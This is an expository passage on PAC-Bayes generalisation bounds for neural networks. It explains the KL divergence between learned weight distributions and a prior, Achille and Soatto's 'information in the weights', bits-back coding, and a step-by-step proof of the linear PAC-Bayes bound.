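# Information in the weights: generalisation bounds from the KL divergence between learned weights and a prior

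## Training error, test error and the KL divergence

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. After training, the weights are all that remains of the data, and the information in the weights measures how much remains. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) advocated it as a better measure of a network's complexity than the number of weights, following a suggestion Hinton and van Camp made in 1993.

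The KL divergence matters mostly because the PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use it to give a guarantee about test error. Roughly, if a network fits its training examples and its weights contain little information about them, it will probably do well on new examples too. Whether the guarantee is useful for a real network depends on its numerical value, which depends on a few definitions.

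### Errors, gaps and bounds

Take a network that sorts images into classes. The input x is a list of pixel values, the label y is the correct class, and the weights w determine which class the network outputs. A loss function scores each output. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Its average over the N training examples is the training error:

L_train(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

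The test error L_test(w) is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls it the true risk. Practitioners can't compute it exactly because they don't know the distribution that the examples come from, so they estimate it on images held out of training. The theory assumes that training and fresh examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is L_test(w) − L_train(w). A network with no training mistakes and a test error of 14% has a gap of 14 percentage points.

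Training rarely uses the 0–1 loss, because small changes to the weights leave it constant and gradient descent therefore has no gradient to use. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss, −ln of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A bound on one of these losses is not a bound of the same size on the other, so it matters which loss a paper's reported figure refers to.

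Why should there be a gap at all? For a classifier that someone fixes before drawing the data, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, ordinary concentration of averages is enough: the training examples are as good as new ones, and the two errors will be close. Training breaks this, since it picks the weights because they suit those particular examples. A generalisation bound has to charge for the picking. In its commonest form it is a statement that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set,

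test error ≤ training error + penalty.

The right-hand side can exceed 100%, in which case the bound is true but useless. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the limit one already knew without any data. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) sets this threshold at the largest value the loss can take, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a classification error bound above 100%.

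A bound below 100% is non-vacuous, but this is a weak test, because the bound can still be worse than guessing. Someone who picks uniformly among K classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, whatever the mix of classes. On a two-class problem, a bound of 60% is non-vacuous because it rules out higher error rates, yet guessing has an expected error of only 50%. With a thousand classes, guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so almost any non-vacuous bound also beats guessing. ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs, has a thousand classes, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered an earlier bound there from 96.5% to 94.1%. Both bounds are better than guessing, but they still allow for a network that gets more than nine photographs in ten wrong.

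### Why counting weights fails

The classical penalty depends on how many different functions the network could have represented. A standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of two-way classifiers can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the bound stays above 100% until there are about as many examples as weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give the example of MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. A fully connected first layer of only 72 units makes such bounds vacuous, because each unit has a weight for each of 784 pixels. That is about 56,000 weights in total, and practical networks have far more.

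The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a large enough α can make the curve fit any labelling of suitably placed points.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what a network can represent. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. The networks still fitted the labels, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The table gives the gap between training and test accuracy, in percentage points, for their networks trained without data augmentation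 or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93 | 89.96 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.61 | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49 | 88.73 |

Within each row, the network, its size and the training algorithm are the same, and only the labels differ. Any penalty computed from the architecture alone is equal in both columns, so one large enough to cover the 90-point gap cannot show that the other gap is only 14 points. The same objection applies to uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm that does not depend on the labels. The ImageNet result was similar, with the network reproducing 95.20% of the random training labels but scoring 0.11% on the test images, where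 guessing gives 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that size alone makes this possible. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table have. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a later result by Nagarajan and Kolter that, in deep learning, a single penalty covering every member of a set of weights must be vacuous if the set is chosen without the data, because such a set includes weights that memorise noise.

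Researchers disagree about how puzzling this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that fitting random labels is not special to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, behaves the same way on CIFAR-10. So does a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits data on a simple curve with low-order terms, but can still fit pure noise by using high-order ones. How much the fit relies on high-order terms matters far more than how many terms are available. Wilson holds that PAC-Bayes theory has described this situation for decades. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a single model, since a model that is short in one description language may be long in another. A milder form of that worry applies to PAC-Bayes. Its theorems hold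 for any prior fixed in advance, but the size of the KL penalty depends on which prior was chosen.

### A distribution in place of fixed weights

Achille and Soatto see no inconsistency in the random-label result if complexity is measured by the information in the weights. But the standard measures of information are of little use for a trained network, which is a single list of numbers. Its entropy is zero because the numbers are fixed, yet writing them out in full as real numbers would take infinitely many digits. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) calls such measures degenerate.

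File size is a poor measure of the information in the weights because it mostly reflects the storage format. The small Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and rounding each weight to 16 bits would halve that figure even if every prediction stayed the same. It is more useful to know how many of the digits matter, which Achille and colleagues test by disturbing the weights. If a sizeable random change to a weight leaves the loss where it was, that weight could have been stored coarsely or discarded. A weight needs many digits if even a tiny change to it ruins the predictions.

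This is why we work with a probability distribution over weights, Q, called the posterior. We can centre Q on the trained weights and let its width in each direction express how much disturbance the network tolerates. To measure how much Q depends on the data, we also need a prior, P, which is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. These names come from Bayesian statistics and are a little misleading. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) describes the prior as a reference distribution and the posterior as unrestricted, so P need not express anyone's beliefs and Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule.

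A stochastic network draws new weights from Q for each prediction. Its training and test errors are the averages of L_train(w) and L_test(w) over draws of w from Q. The PAC-Bayes theorems relate these two averages.

### The KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If q and p are the two probability densities,

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(w) ln( q(w) / p(w) ) dw.

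The KL divergence is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. For example, if P spreads its probability evenly over eight boxes and Q puts all of its probability in one, the ratio in that box is 8. The divergence is then ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, which equals the three bits needed to identify one box among eight.

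The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Measuring the weights in other units changes both densities by the same factor, so the divergence does not change. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a region that has zero probability under P.

For Gaussian distributions there is a closed formula, and one weight is enough to see where it comes from. Let Q have mean μ and variance σ², and let P have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². At a given w the logarithm of the density ratio is

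½ ln(σ₀²/σ²) − (w−μ)²/(2σ²) + (w−μ₀)²/(2σ₀²).

Now average over w drawn from Q. The mean of (w−μ)² is σ², so the middle term becomes −½. The mean of (w−μ₀)² is σ² + (μ−μ₀)². Hence

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ln(σ₀²/σ²) + (μ−μ₀)²/σ₀² + σ²/σ₀² − 1 ].

The logarithm grows as Q becomes narrower than P, and the squared term grows as the mean of Q moves away from the mean of P, measured in units of the prior's width.

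Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that after training the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ln 100 + 1 + 0.01 − 1 ] = ½ × 4.615 ≈ 2.31 nats,

or 3.3 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the logarithm. The order of the two distributions matters as well: with Q and P exchanged, the same formula gives about 97 nats, because the wide distribution keeps landing where the narrow one has almost no density.

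With the same prior, other posteriors give the following values.

| Posterior mean | Posterior variance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91 |
| 1 | approaching 0 | grows without limit |

In the top row the posterior equals the prior, so the weight holds no information from the data. Further down, each hundredfold cut in the variance adds about 2.3 nats, which is the information in one more decimal digit. A weight with no spread at all has an infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. This is the fixed-weight problem again, and it is why many of the bounds apply to a stochastic network and not to the ordinary network that uses the mean weights. A fixed weight has a finite divergence only if the prior puts positive probability on that exact value, which can happen when one rounds weights to a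 finite list of values.

For d weights at once, with mean vectors μ and μ₀ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ₀, Dziugaite and Roy give the general formula:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ) − d + (μ−μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ−μ₀) + ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ) ].

If the weights are independent under both distributions, the divergence is the sum of the one-weight values. At 2.31 nats for each of its 1,649,402 weights, the small Inception network would have a divergence of 3.8 million nats. The labels of the CIFAR-10 training set, at ln 10 nats for each of 50,000 images, total about 115,000 nats. Achille and colleagues point out that the divergence must be much smaller than this total to be useful, because otherwise we cannot rule out that the weights have memorised the labels. Spread evenly over the weights, 115,000 nats is 0.07 per weight. A weight that keeps the prior's full variance reaches 0.07 nats when its mean moves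 a little more than a third of a standard deviation.

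## Achille and Soatto's definition of information in the weights

Training a network does not specify a posterior Q over its weights. To measure the information in the weights, one has to choose how wide Q should be in each direction, and the divergence from the prior depends on that choice. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) choose Q to be as close to the prior as possible without raising the training loss too much.

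### The trade-off

Write D for the training set. The definition starts from a quantity that they call the complexity of the task at level β:

C_β(D; P, Q) = E_Q[ L_D(w) ] + β KL(Q‖P).

L_D(w) is the cross-entropy loss of the network with weights w, summed over the N training examples, Σᵢ −ln p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ), where p_w(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for input x. E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q, P is the prior, and β is a positive number that the analyst picks. The information in the weights for this task at level β is KL(Q*‖P), where Q* is the posterior that minimises C_β.

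The loss and the factor β help to select Q*, but neither is part of the information. The formula depends only on the training set and the analyst's choices, so using it doesn't require knowing the distribution that the examples come from. Some formulas in this literature use the average loss instead of the total, and they give the same Q* if β is divided by N.

β works as a price. Moving Q one more nat away from P is worthwhile only if it lowers the total loss by more than β nats. For an example, take one weight with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the total loss exceeds its minimum by 50(w−1)². The best posterior is then a Gaussian with mean 100/(100+β) and variance β/(100+β).

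| β | Mean of Q* | Variance of Q* | Expected excess loss (nats) | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4.96 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.22 |
| growing without limit | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

When β is large, the posterior falls back to the prior and the weight holds no information. As β shrinks, the posterior closes in on the best value and the information keeps growing. Plotting the loss against the information gives a falling curve whose slope at each point is −β, and no posterior lies below it.

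Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, traced such curves for a convolutional network, a standard design for images. They trained it in the usual way for 180 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it on C_β for five more, and repeated this for a range of β. The loss fell fastest with added information on MNIST, followed by Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On each dataset the network stopped fitting the labels quite abruptly once β passed some value, which was much lower for CIFAR-100 than for MNIST. This matches the expected order of difficulty, but it is a mild test because that order was already well known.

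### From mutual information to a free choice of prior

The divergence played a smaller role in the earlier work. In the 2018 journal version of their paper, Achille and Soatto split the expected cross-entropy loss into four terms. Three add to the loss: the error that would remain even if the data distribution were known, what the weights have not learned about that distribution, and the mismatch between the network's output probabilities and the best ones available given its weights. The fourth term, which is subtracted, is information that the weights hold about the training labels but that does not help in learning the distribution. Training can therefore lower the loss by memorising labels.

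The obvious remedy is to add the fourth term back as a penalty, but estimating it is at least as hard as fitting the network. Achille and Soatto replaced it with something larger, the mutual information I(w;D) between the weights and the dataset, and so arrived at the objective

expected loss + β I(w;D).

This is still out of reach. Mutual information compares Q with its own average over all the datasets that one might have drawn, and in practice there is only one dataset. Call that average Q̄. For any fixed P,

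E_D[ KL(Q‖P) ] = I(w;D) + KL(Q̄‖P).

The last term is never negative, so the divergence from a fixed P, averaged over datasets, is at least as large as the mutual information. Because they had only a single dataset, Achille and Soatto dropped the average, which leaves the formula for C_β. But they had introduced the divergence as a computable substitute for mutual information, and the ideal P was the one that matched Q̄.

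By 2019, the divergence from P had become the definition of the information, with mutual information as its average value under the best possible prior. P can be any distribution fixed before the data are seen. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks* already has this formula, but it uses the name "information in the parameters" for the divergence of any Q from P. Taking the divergence at the minimum of C_β, as *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) had suggested, removes one free choice, that of Q.

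Achille and Soatto's definition gives a value for one network trained on one dataset, even if the training algorithm is deterministic. The mutual information I(w;D) has no value for a single dataset, and it can be infinite when a deterministic algorithm maps each dataset to one exact set of weights. A drawback of their definition is that the value depends on the prior P.

### A choice of code, not a belief

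Achille and colleagues first call P and Q the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" to keep readers from giving them a Bayesian meaning, then return to the usual names. Q describes disturbances that one could apply to the weights but never does. It can hardly be a belief about the weights, because they are known after training, and a distribution that expressed our knowledge of them would put all its probability on one point. Q is also different from the scatter of results over repeated training runs, and from the noise that stochastic gradient descent introduces by computing each step from a random batch of examples. Making Q Gaussian is a choice about how to encode the weights, not a claim that trained weights follow a Gaussian.

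For β = 1 the formula nevertheless matches one that Bayesians use. A Bayesian neural network treats P as a real prior and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(w|D) = P(w) e^(−L_D(w)) / Z, where Z = ∫ P(w) e^(−L_D(w)) dw.

The factor e^(−L_D(w)) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to all the training labels together, and Z, the "evidence", is the average of that probability over the prior. Solve the first equation for L_D(w), average over Q and add KL(Q‖P). The terms in ln P(w) cancel, and

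E_Q[ L_D(w) ] + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P(w|D)) − ln Z.

Since Z does not depend on Q, minimising C₁ means bringing Q as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior. This is variational inference, whose usual objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is C₁ with the sign reversed.

For other values of β, the same algebra gives a minimiser proportional to P(w) e^(−L_D(w)/β), provided Q can be any distribution. With β = ½ each example counts as if it appeared twice, and with β = 2 it counts half as much. A strict Bayesian has no reason to reweight the examples, but Achille and colleagues treat β as adjustable and do not need a true posterior for Q to approximate.

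### Sending the weights as a message

If P and Q are codes, the divergence should be the length of some message. Hinton and van Camp described one in their 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. They have agreed on an architecture, a prior and a training algorithm. The sender trains the network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the corrections that turn its predictions into the correct outputs. Hinton and van Camp worked with numerical outputs and squared errors. For classification, a label that the network gives probability p takes −ln p nats to send, so the corrections take L_D(w) nats in total.

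What do the weights cost? A simple scheme rounds all of them to the same fine precision and codes them with a Gaussian prior. The cost then grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is the penalty that practitioners know as weight decay. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because many weights would do just as well with few digits. Their alternative is to send a noisy weight:

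1. The sender uses a stream of random bits to pick a precise value w from Q, to within a tiny tolerance t. The probability of that value is tQ(w), so picking it uses up −ln(tQ(w)) nats of random bits.
2. The sender transmits w in a code designed for P, at a cost of −ln(tP(w)) nats.
3. The sender transmits the corrections.
4. The receiver, who now has all the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q. From Q and w the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used.

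The random bits have therefore arrived as well. If the sender had used a second compressed message as the random stream, the receiver would now have that message for free, so it is fair to subtract its length from the bill. The net cost of the weight is

−ln(tP(w)) + ln(tQ(w)) = ln( Q(w)/P(w) ),

and its average over Q is KL(Q‖P). This is the "bits back" argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990.

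The weight from the previous section has a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.01, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. At a tolerance of 0.001, the sender uses 8.33 nats on average to transmit the weight, and the receiver recovers 6.02 of them. The difference is 2.31 nats, the same value the divergence formula gave. At a tolerance of one millionth, the two figures rise to 15.24 and 12.93, but the difference is still 2.31.

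The reduction in coding length depends on the receiver also getting the labels. Someone who downloads a network without its training data can't rerun the training to reconstruct Q, so they have to store the full 8.33 nats. For this reason, Achille and colleagues accept the divergence as a coding length only for weights sent with the dataset.

At β = 1, C₁ is the length of the whole message. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) used this equivalence to train most kinds of network on an objective that is both a variational objective and a description length. The equivalence also makes the coding interpretation testable, because a good network should make the message short.

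### How well variational codes compress

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, ran that test on the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sending the labels without a model takes log₂ 10 bits each, or 199 kilobits for the MNIST training set and 166 kilobits for CIFAR-10's. They minimised C₁ using a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, and compared the result with a code that sends no weights.

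They call that code prequential. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a model, and both sides train a network on it. The sender encodes the next block using that network's predictions, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until all the labels are sent. If the two sides share the random seed, they always hold the same network. The message length is the sum of the losses on labels the network had not yet seen, so a network that generalises well from early on gives a short message.

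| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Sequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational row is from their table. Their text gives 24.1 kilobits for MNIST, and lower accuracies of 95.5% on MNIST and 61.6% on CIFAR-10. Either way, the variational code is at least five times as long as the sequential one on MNIST and about twice as long on CIFAR-10. Unlike the two codes that store the weights directly, it compresses the labels. But the networks that gave the shortest variational codes were small, and on CIFAR-10 they misclassified about a third of the test images.

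This was surprising, because the variational method minimises code length directly and the sequential method does not. By the identity above, the variational code length exceeds −ln Z by KL(Q‖P(w|D)). Blier and Ollivier suggested that the optimiser may have missed the best Q, or that a Gaussian with independent weights may be too simple to resemble the Bayesian posterior. A third possibility is that −ln Z itself exceeds the sequential code length. They doubted that the prior was the cause, since Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results, and they left the question open.

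The result means that a large value for the information in the weights is only weak evidence that they contain much information about the data. In practice Q comes from a restricted family, and the divergence may be large because that family is poor. For one fully connected network on MNIST, the divergence made up about half of the variational code and the loss made up the rest.

Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's loss on the training labels from the sequential code length, and interpret the difference as another estimate of the information that the trained weights contain about the data. On CIFAR-10 this is at most 45.3 kilobits, or about 31,400 nats, compared with 115,000 nats for the labels themselves. The difference is not a KL divergence from a prior over weights, so one can't simply insert it into a bound that requires one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description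 Length* (2020) applies both codes to small classifiers and uses the divergence to measure a classifier's complexity.

### Hard cases

A weight that has no effect on the output adds no information under this definition if the prior treats the weights as independent. Giving that weight its prior distribution leaves the loss unchanged and reduces its share of the divergence to zero.

This works only if Q's centre can change as well as its width. Later in the same paper, Achille and colleagues use Gaussians that stay centred on the trained weights. If training left the useless weight at 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the best such Gaussian has variance 1 and a divergence of 0.5 nats. A million such weights would add half a million nats to the measured information despite being useless.

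Under a Gaussian prior, the minimising posterior always has some spread, because a posterior with none would have infinite divergence. If the prior is instead a list of allowed values with probabilities, the divergence of an exact weight is −ln P(w). For a weight rounded to one of 256 equally probable values, this is ln 256, which is 5.55 nats or 8 bits. C₁ is then the length of a two-part message that gives the weights first and the corrections after them. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks* extends this to a prior that gives more probability to weights that a short program can print. The information is then the length of the shortest such program, up to a constant, and no algorithm can compute it in general.

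The hardest case is a change of prior. Keep the posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.01, and measure it against four different Gaussians.

| Prior mean | Prior variance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 6.41 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50 |

The network is the same in every row. Achille and colleagues report an even wider spread for a toy model that estimates the mean of 100 random numbers. The best Gaussian prior gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, while using the average of Q over all datasets as the prior gave about 4. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with a model that has a single weight, because Q would have to be narrower than P by a factor of roughly e^4000. The example is therefore better evidence that the choice of prior affects the result than of the size of that effect.

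### Does it measure anything?

One objection is that the divergence measures nothing about the network, because it can take almost any value depending on an arbitrary choice of P. Shortest-program length also depends on a choice, that of the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every object. No such constant limits how much the divergence changes with P, and setting P equal to Q makes it zero, which would mean that the weights contain no information.

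Achille and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and grant that it "may appear cumbersome". They defend it mainly by saying that they need the freedom to choose. Mutual information has a direct link to test error but cannot be computed from one dataset. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights, can be computed from one network but has no direct link to test error. The same definition gives both quantities under different priors, which lets them look for relations between the two.

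They also concede that in typical deep networks the description length of the weights can easily exceed that of the labels. They therefore study how the information changes with β while P and the family of posteriors stay fixed, rather than its absolute value.

This second answer is sound for some comparisons. If a Gaussian prior is already much wider than the posterior, making it ten times wider adds about 2.3 nats per weight whatever the posterior is, so the difference between two trained copies of one architecture hardly changes. The answer fails for architectures of different sizes, because the same widening would add 3.8 million nats to the small Inception network of the previous section and far less to a network with far fewer weights. The 2018 paper had an extreme form of this problem, because its prior density was proportional to 1/|w|, which has an infinite total, so the information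 was defined only up to an arbitrary constant. The constant does not affect training, because it does not move the minimum, but Achille and Soatto acknowledged that it made their bound on test error vacuous.

A bound on test error depends on the value of the KL divergence, so knowing only how it changes is not enough. The bound holds for any prior P that is fixed before seeing the data, though a bad choice makes the guarantee weak. This condition also rules out setting P equal to Q after training. Hinton and van Camp did not fully meet it, because they let training adjust the mean and variance of their prior. They remarked that "this is a funny kind of prior" and ignored the bits needed to send the two extra numbers. The omission is negligible in a message that also carries thousands of weights, but a guarantee about test error would need an explicit correction for it.

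## How the PAC-Bayes theorem turns the divergence into a bound on test error

For weights fixed before drawing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error can understate the test error. With N independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

L_test(w) ≤ L_train(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.9 percentage points. The inequality does not cover trained weights, because training selects them to fit those examples. Suppose, for comparison, that 1,000 people each guess ten tosses of a fair coin. Each person has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62%. Someone who does is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten correctly.

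For a list of M candidates, the simplest correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one candidate breaks its inequality is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/M turns ln(1/δ) into ln(M/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works out the case of 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the penalty rises to 6.2 points. The same tutorial then takes a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, and the penalty is 589 points. (The tutorial prints 13.58 for this penalty, but its formula gives 5.89.)

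The candidates can have unequal shares of δ. If candidate w gets the share P(w)·δ, where the P(w) add up to one, its penalty contains ln(1/P(w)) instead of ln M. This P is already a prior in the PAC-Bayes sense. Van Erven (2014) points out in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that the method is crude when many candidates behave alike, and that it breaks down for continuous weights, where every P(w) is zero.

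The PAC-Bayes theorem fixes both problems by replacing ln(1/P(w)) with KL(Q‖P). If a million networks have equal prior probability, a posterior that picks one of them has a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If 1,000 of them work equally well, a posterior spread evenly over those 1,000 has a divergence of only 6.9 nats.

### The change-of-measure inequality

The divergence enters through an inequality about averages. For any function f of the weights,

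E_Q[ f(w) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^f(w) ].

To prove it, move the divergence to the left. Since KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q,

E_Q[ f ] − KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( e^f · P/Q ) ] ≤ ln E_Q[ e^f · P/Q ] ≤ ln E_P[ e^f ].

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. In the second, the Q in the denominator cancels the Q we average over, leaving an average over P.

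In the earlier example, P is uniform over eight boxes and Q puts all its probability in one. Let f be 5 in that box and 0 in the others. The average of f under Q is then 5. On the right-hand side, the divergence is 2.08 and the logarithm is ln((e⁵ + 7)/8) = 2.97, which add up to 5.05. Concentrating Q where f is large raises the average, but it also moves Q away from P, and the divergence limits the increase.

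To get a generalisation bound, we let f measure how far the training error falls below the test error. Training tends to push Q towards weights where f is large. But we can bound the average of e^f under P, because P does not depend on the training data.

### The proof

The argument follows McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, whose proof adapts one by the statistician Olivier Catoni, with one shortcut in the first step. Choose a number β > ½ before seeing the data, write a = 1 − e^(−1/β), and let

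f(w) = N [ a·L_test(w) − L_train(w)/β ].

1. Concentration for fixed weights. Hold w fixed and average over possible training sets. Because the examples are independent, the average of e^(−N·L_train(w)/β) is the N-th power of the average of e^(−loss/β) for one example. The curve e^(−x/β) bends upwards, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line 1 − ax that joins its endpoints. The average for one example is therefore at most 1 − a·L_test(w), which is at most e^(−a·L_test(w)). Taking the N-th power and rearranging gives E_D[ e^f(w) ] ≤ 1.

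2. Averaging over the prior. This holds for every w, so it also holds on average when w comes from P. Since P does not depend on the data, we can swap the order of the two averages: E_D[ E_P[ e^f(w) ] ] ≤ 1.

3. Markov's inequality. The inner average, E_P[ e^f(w) ], is a positive number that depends only on the training set, and its mean is at most 1. A positive quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, ln E_P[ e^f(w) ] ≤ ln(1/δ).

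4. Change of measure. For any such training set, the inequality of the previous subsection gives E_Q[ f(w) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ), whatever Q is.

Write L_train(Q) and L_test(Q) for the averages of the two errors over draws from Q. Putting the definition of f into step 4 and dividing by Na gives a bound on L_test(Q). It becomes tidier if we use the fact that aβ is at least 1 − 1/(2β), which is positive because β > ½:

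L_test(Q) ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) · [ L_train(Q) + (β/N)·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) ].

This is the linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound. Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only a little, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. A failure probability of 5% adds 3.0 nats to the divergence, and one in a million adds 13.8. If we average over training sets instead of using Markov's inequality, the ln(1/δ) term disappears, but the bound then holds only on average over training sets.

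### What each assumption does

We could write the average in step 1 as an N-th power because the training examples were independent. If a training set of 10,000 images consists of 5,000 images that each appear twice, the exponent is 5,000, and a bound computed with N = 10,000 has a penalty half the size it should be.

Step 1 also requires a bounded loss, because the straight line lies above the curve only between 0 and 1. A more fundamental reason for the bound is that an average over N examples can miss a rare but enormous loss. Suppose a network gives a loss of one million on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest. About 90% of training sets of 10,000 examples will contain no such input, so the training loss on them will be zero although the expected loss is 10.

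Step 2 needs the prior to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, P could be set equal to Q after training. For a network that has memorised 10,000 random labels, the divergence and the training error would then both be zero. At β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula would put the test error below 0.06%, even though the network does no better than chance on new examples.

The proof does not depend on the architecture, the number of weights or the training algorithm, and it holds even if no weights in the support of P have low error.

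### The same objective as Achille and Soatto's

Achille and colleagues use the linear form to connect their definition to test error. For fixed β, δ and N, the factor in front of the bracket and the term in ln(1/δ) do not depend on Q. The Q that gives the lowest bound is therefore the one that minimises

L_train(Q) + (β/N)·KL(Q‖P).

This is their objective C_β divided by N, because C_β contains the summed training loss L_D(w), not the average. Both therefore have the same minimiser. The division is easy to overlook because their statement of the theorem uses L_D in place of the average, which would make the first term N times too large.

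The information in the weights is therefore the divergence in the lowest linear bound available at that β, as long as the loss meets the theorem's conditions. β still multiplies the divergence, but in the bound it also determines the factor in front. A larger β makes the divergence term larger but brings the factor closer to 1, from 2 at β = 1 to 1.2 at β = 3 and 1.05 at β = 10. McAllester remarks that there is little point in going beyond 10, since raising β further could reduce the factor by at most another 5%.

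The best β depends on the training error, which is unknown when β has to be chosen. McAllester therefore lists k values of β beforehand and applies the union bound to them, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). For ten values, this adds about 2.3 nats. Reporting the lowest bound along Achille and Soatto's curve of loss against information requires the same small correction.

### The square-root, binary KL and Catoni forms

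The linear form is convenient to minimise but seldom the tightest. Other forms come from changing the function f that compares the training and test errors. The general theorem in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) allows any convex f, with a correction for the average of its exponential under the prior.

A natural choice for error rates is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that comes up heads with probability q and one with probability p:

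kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

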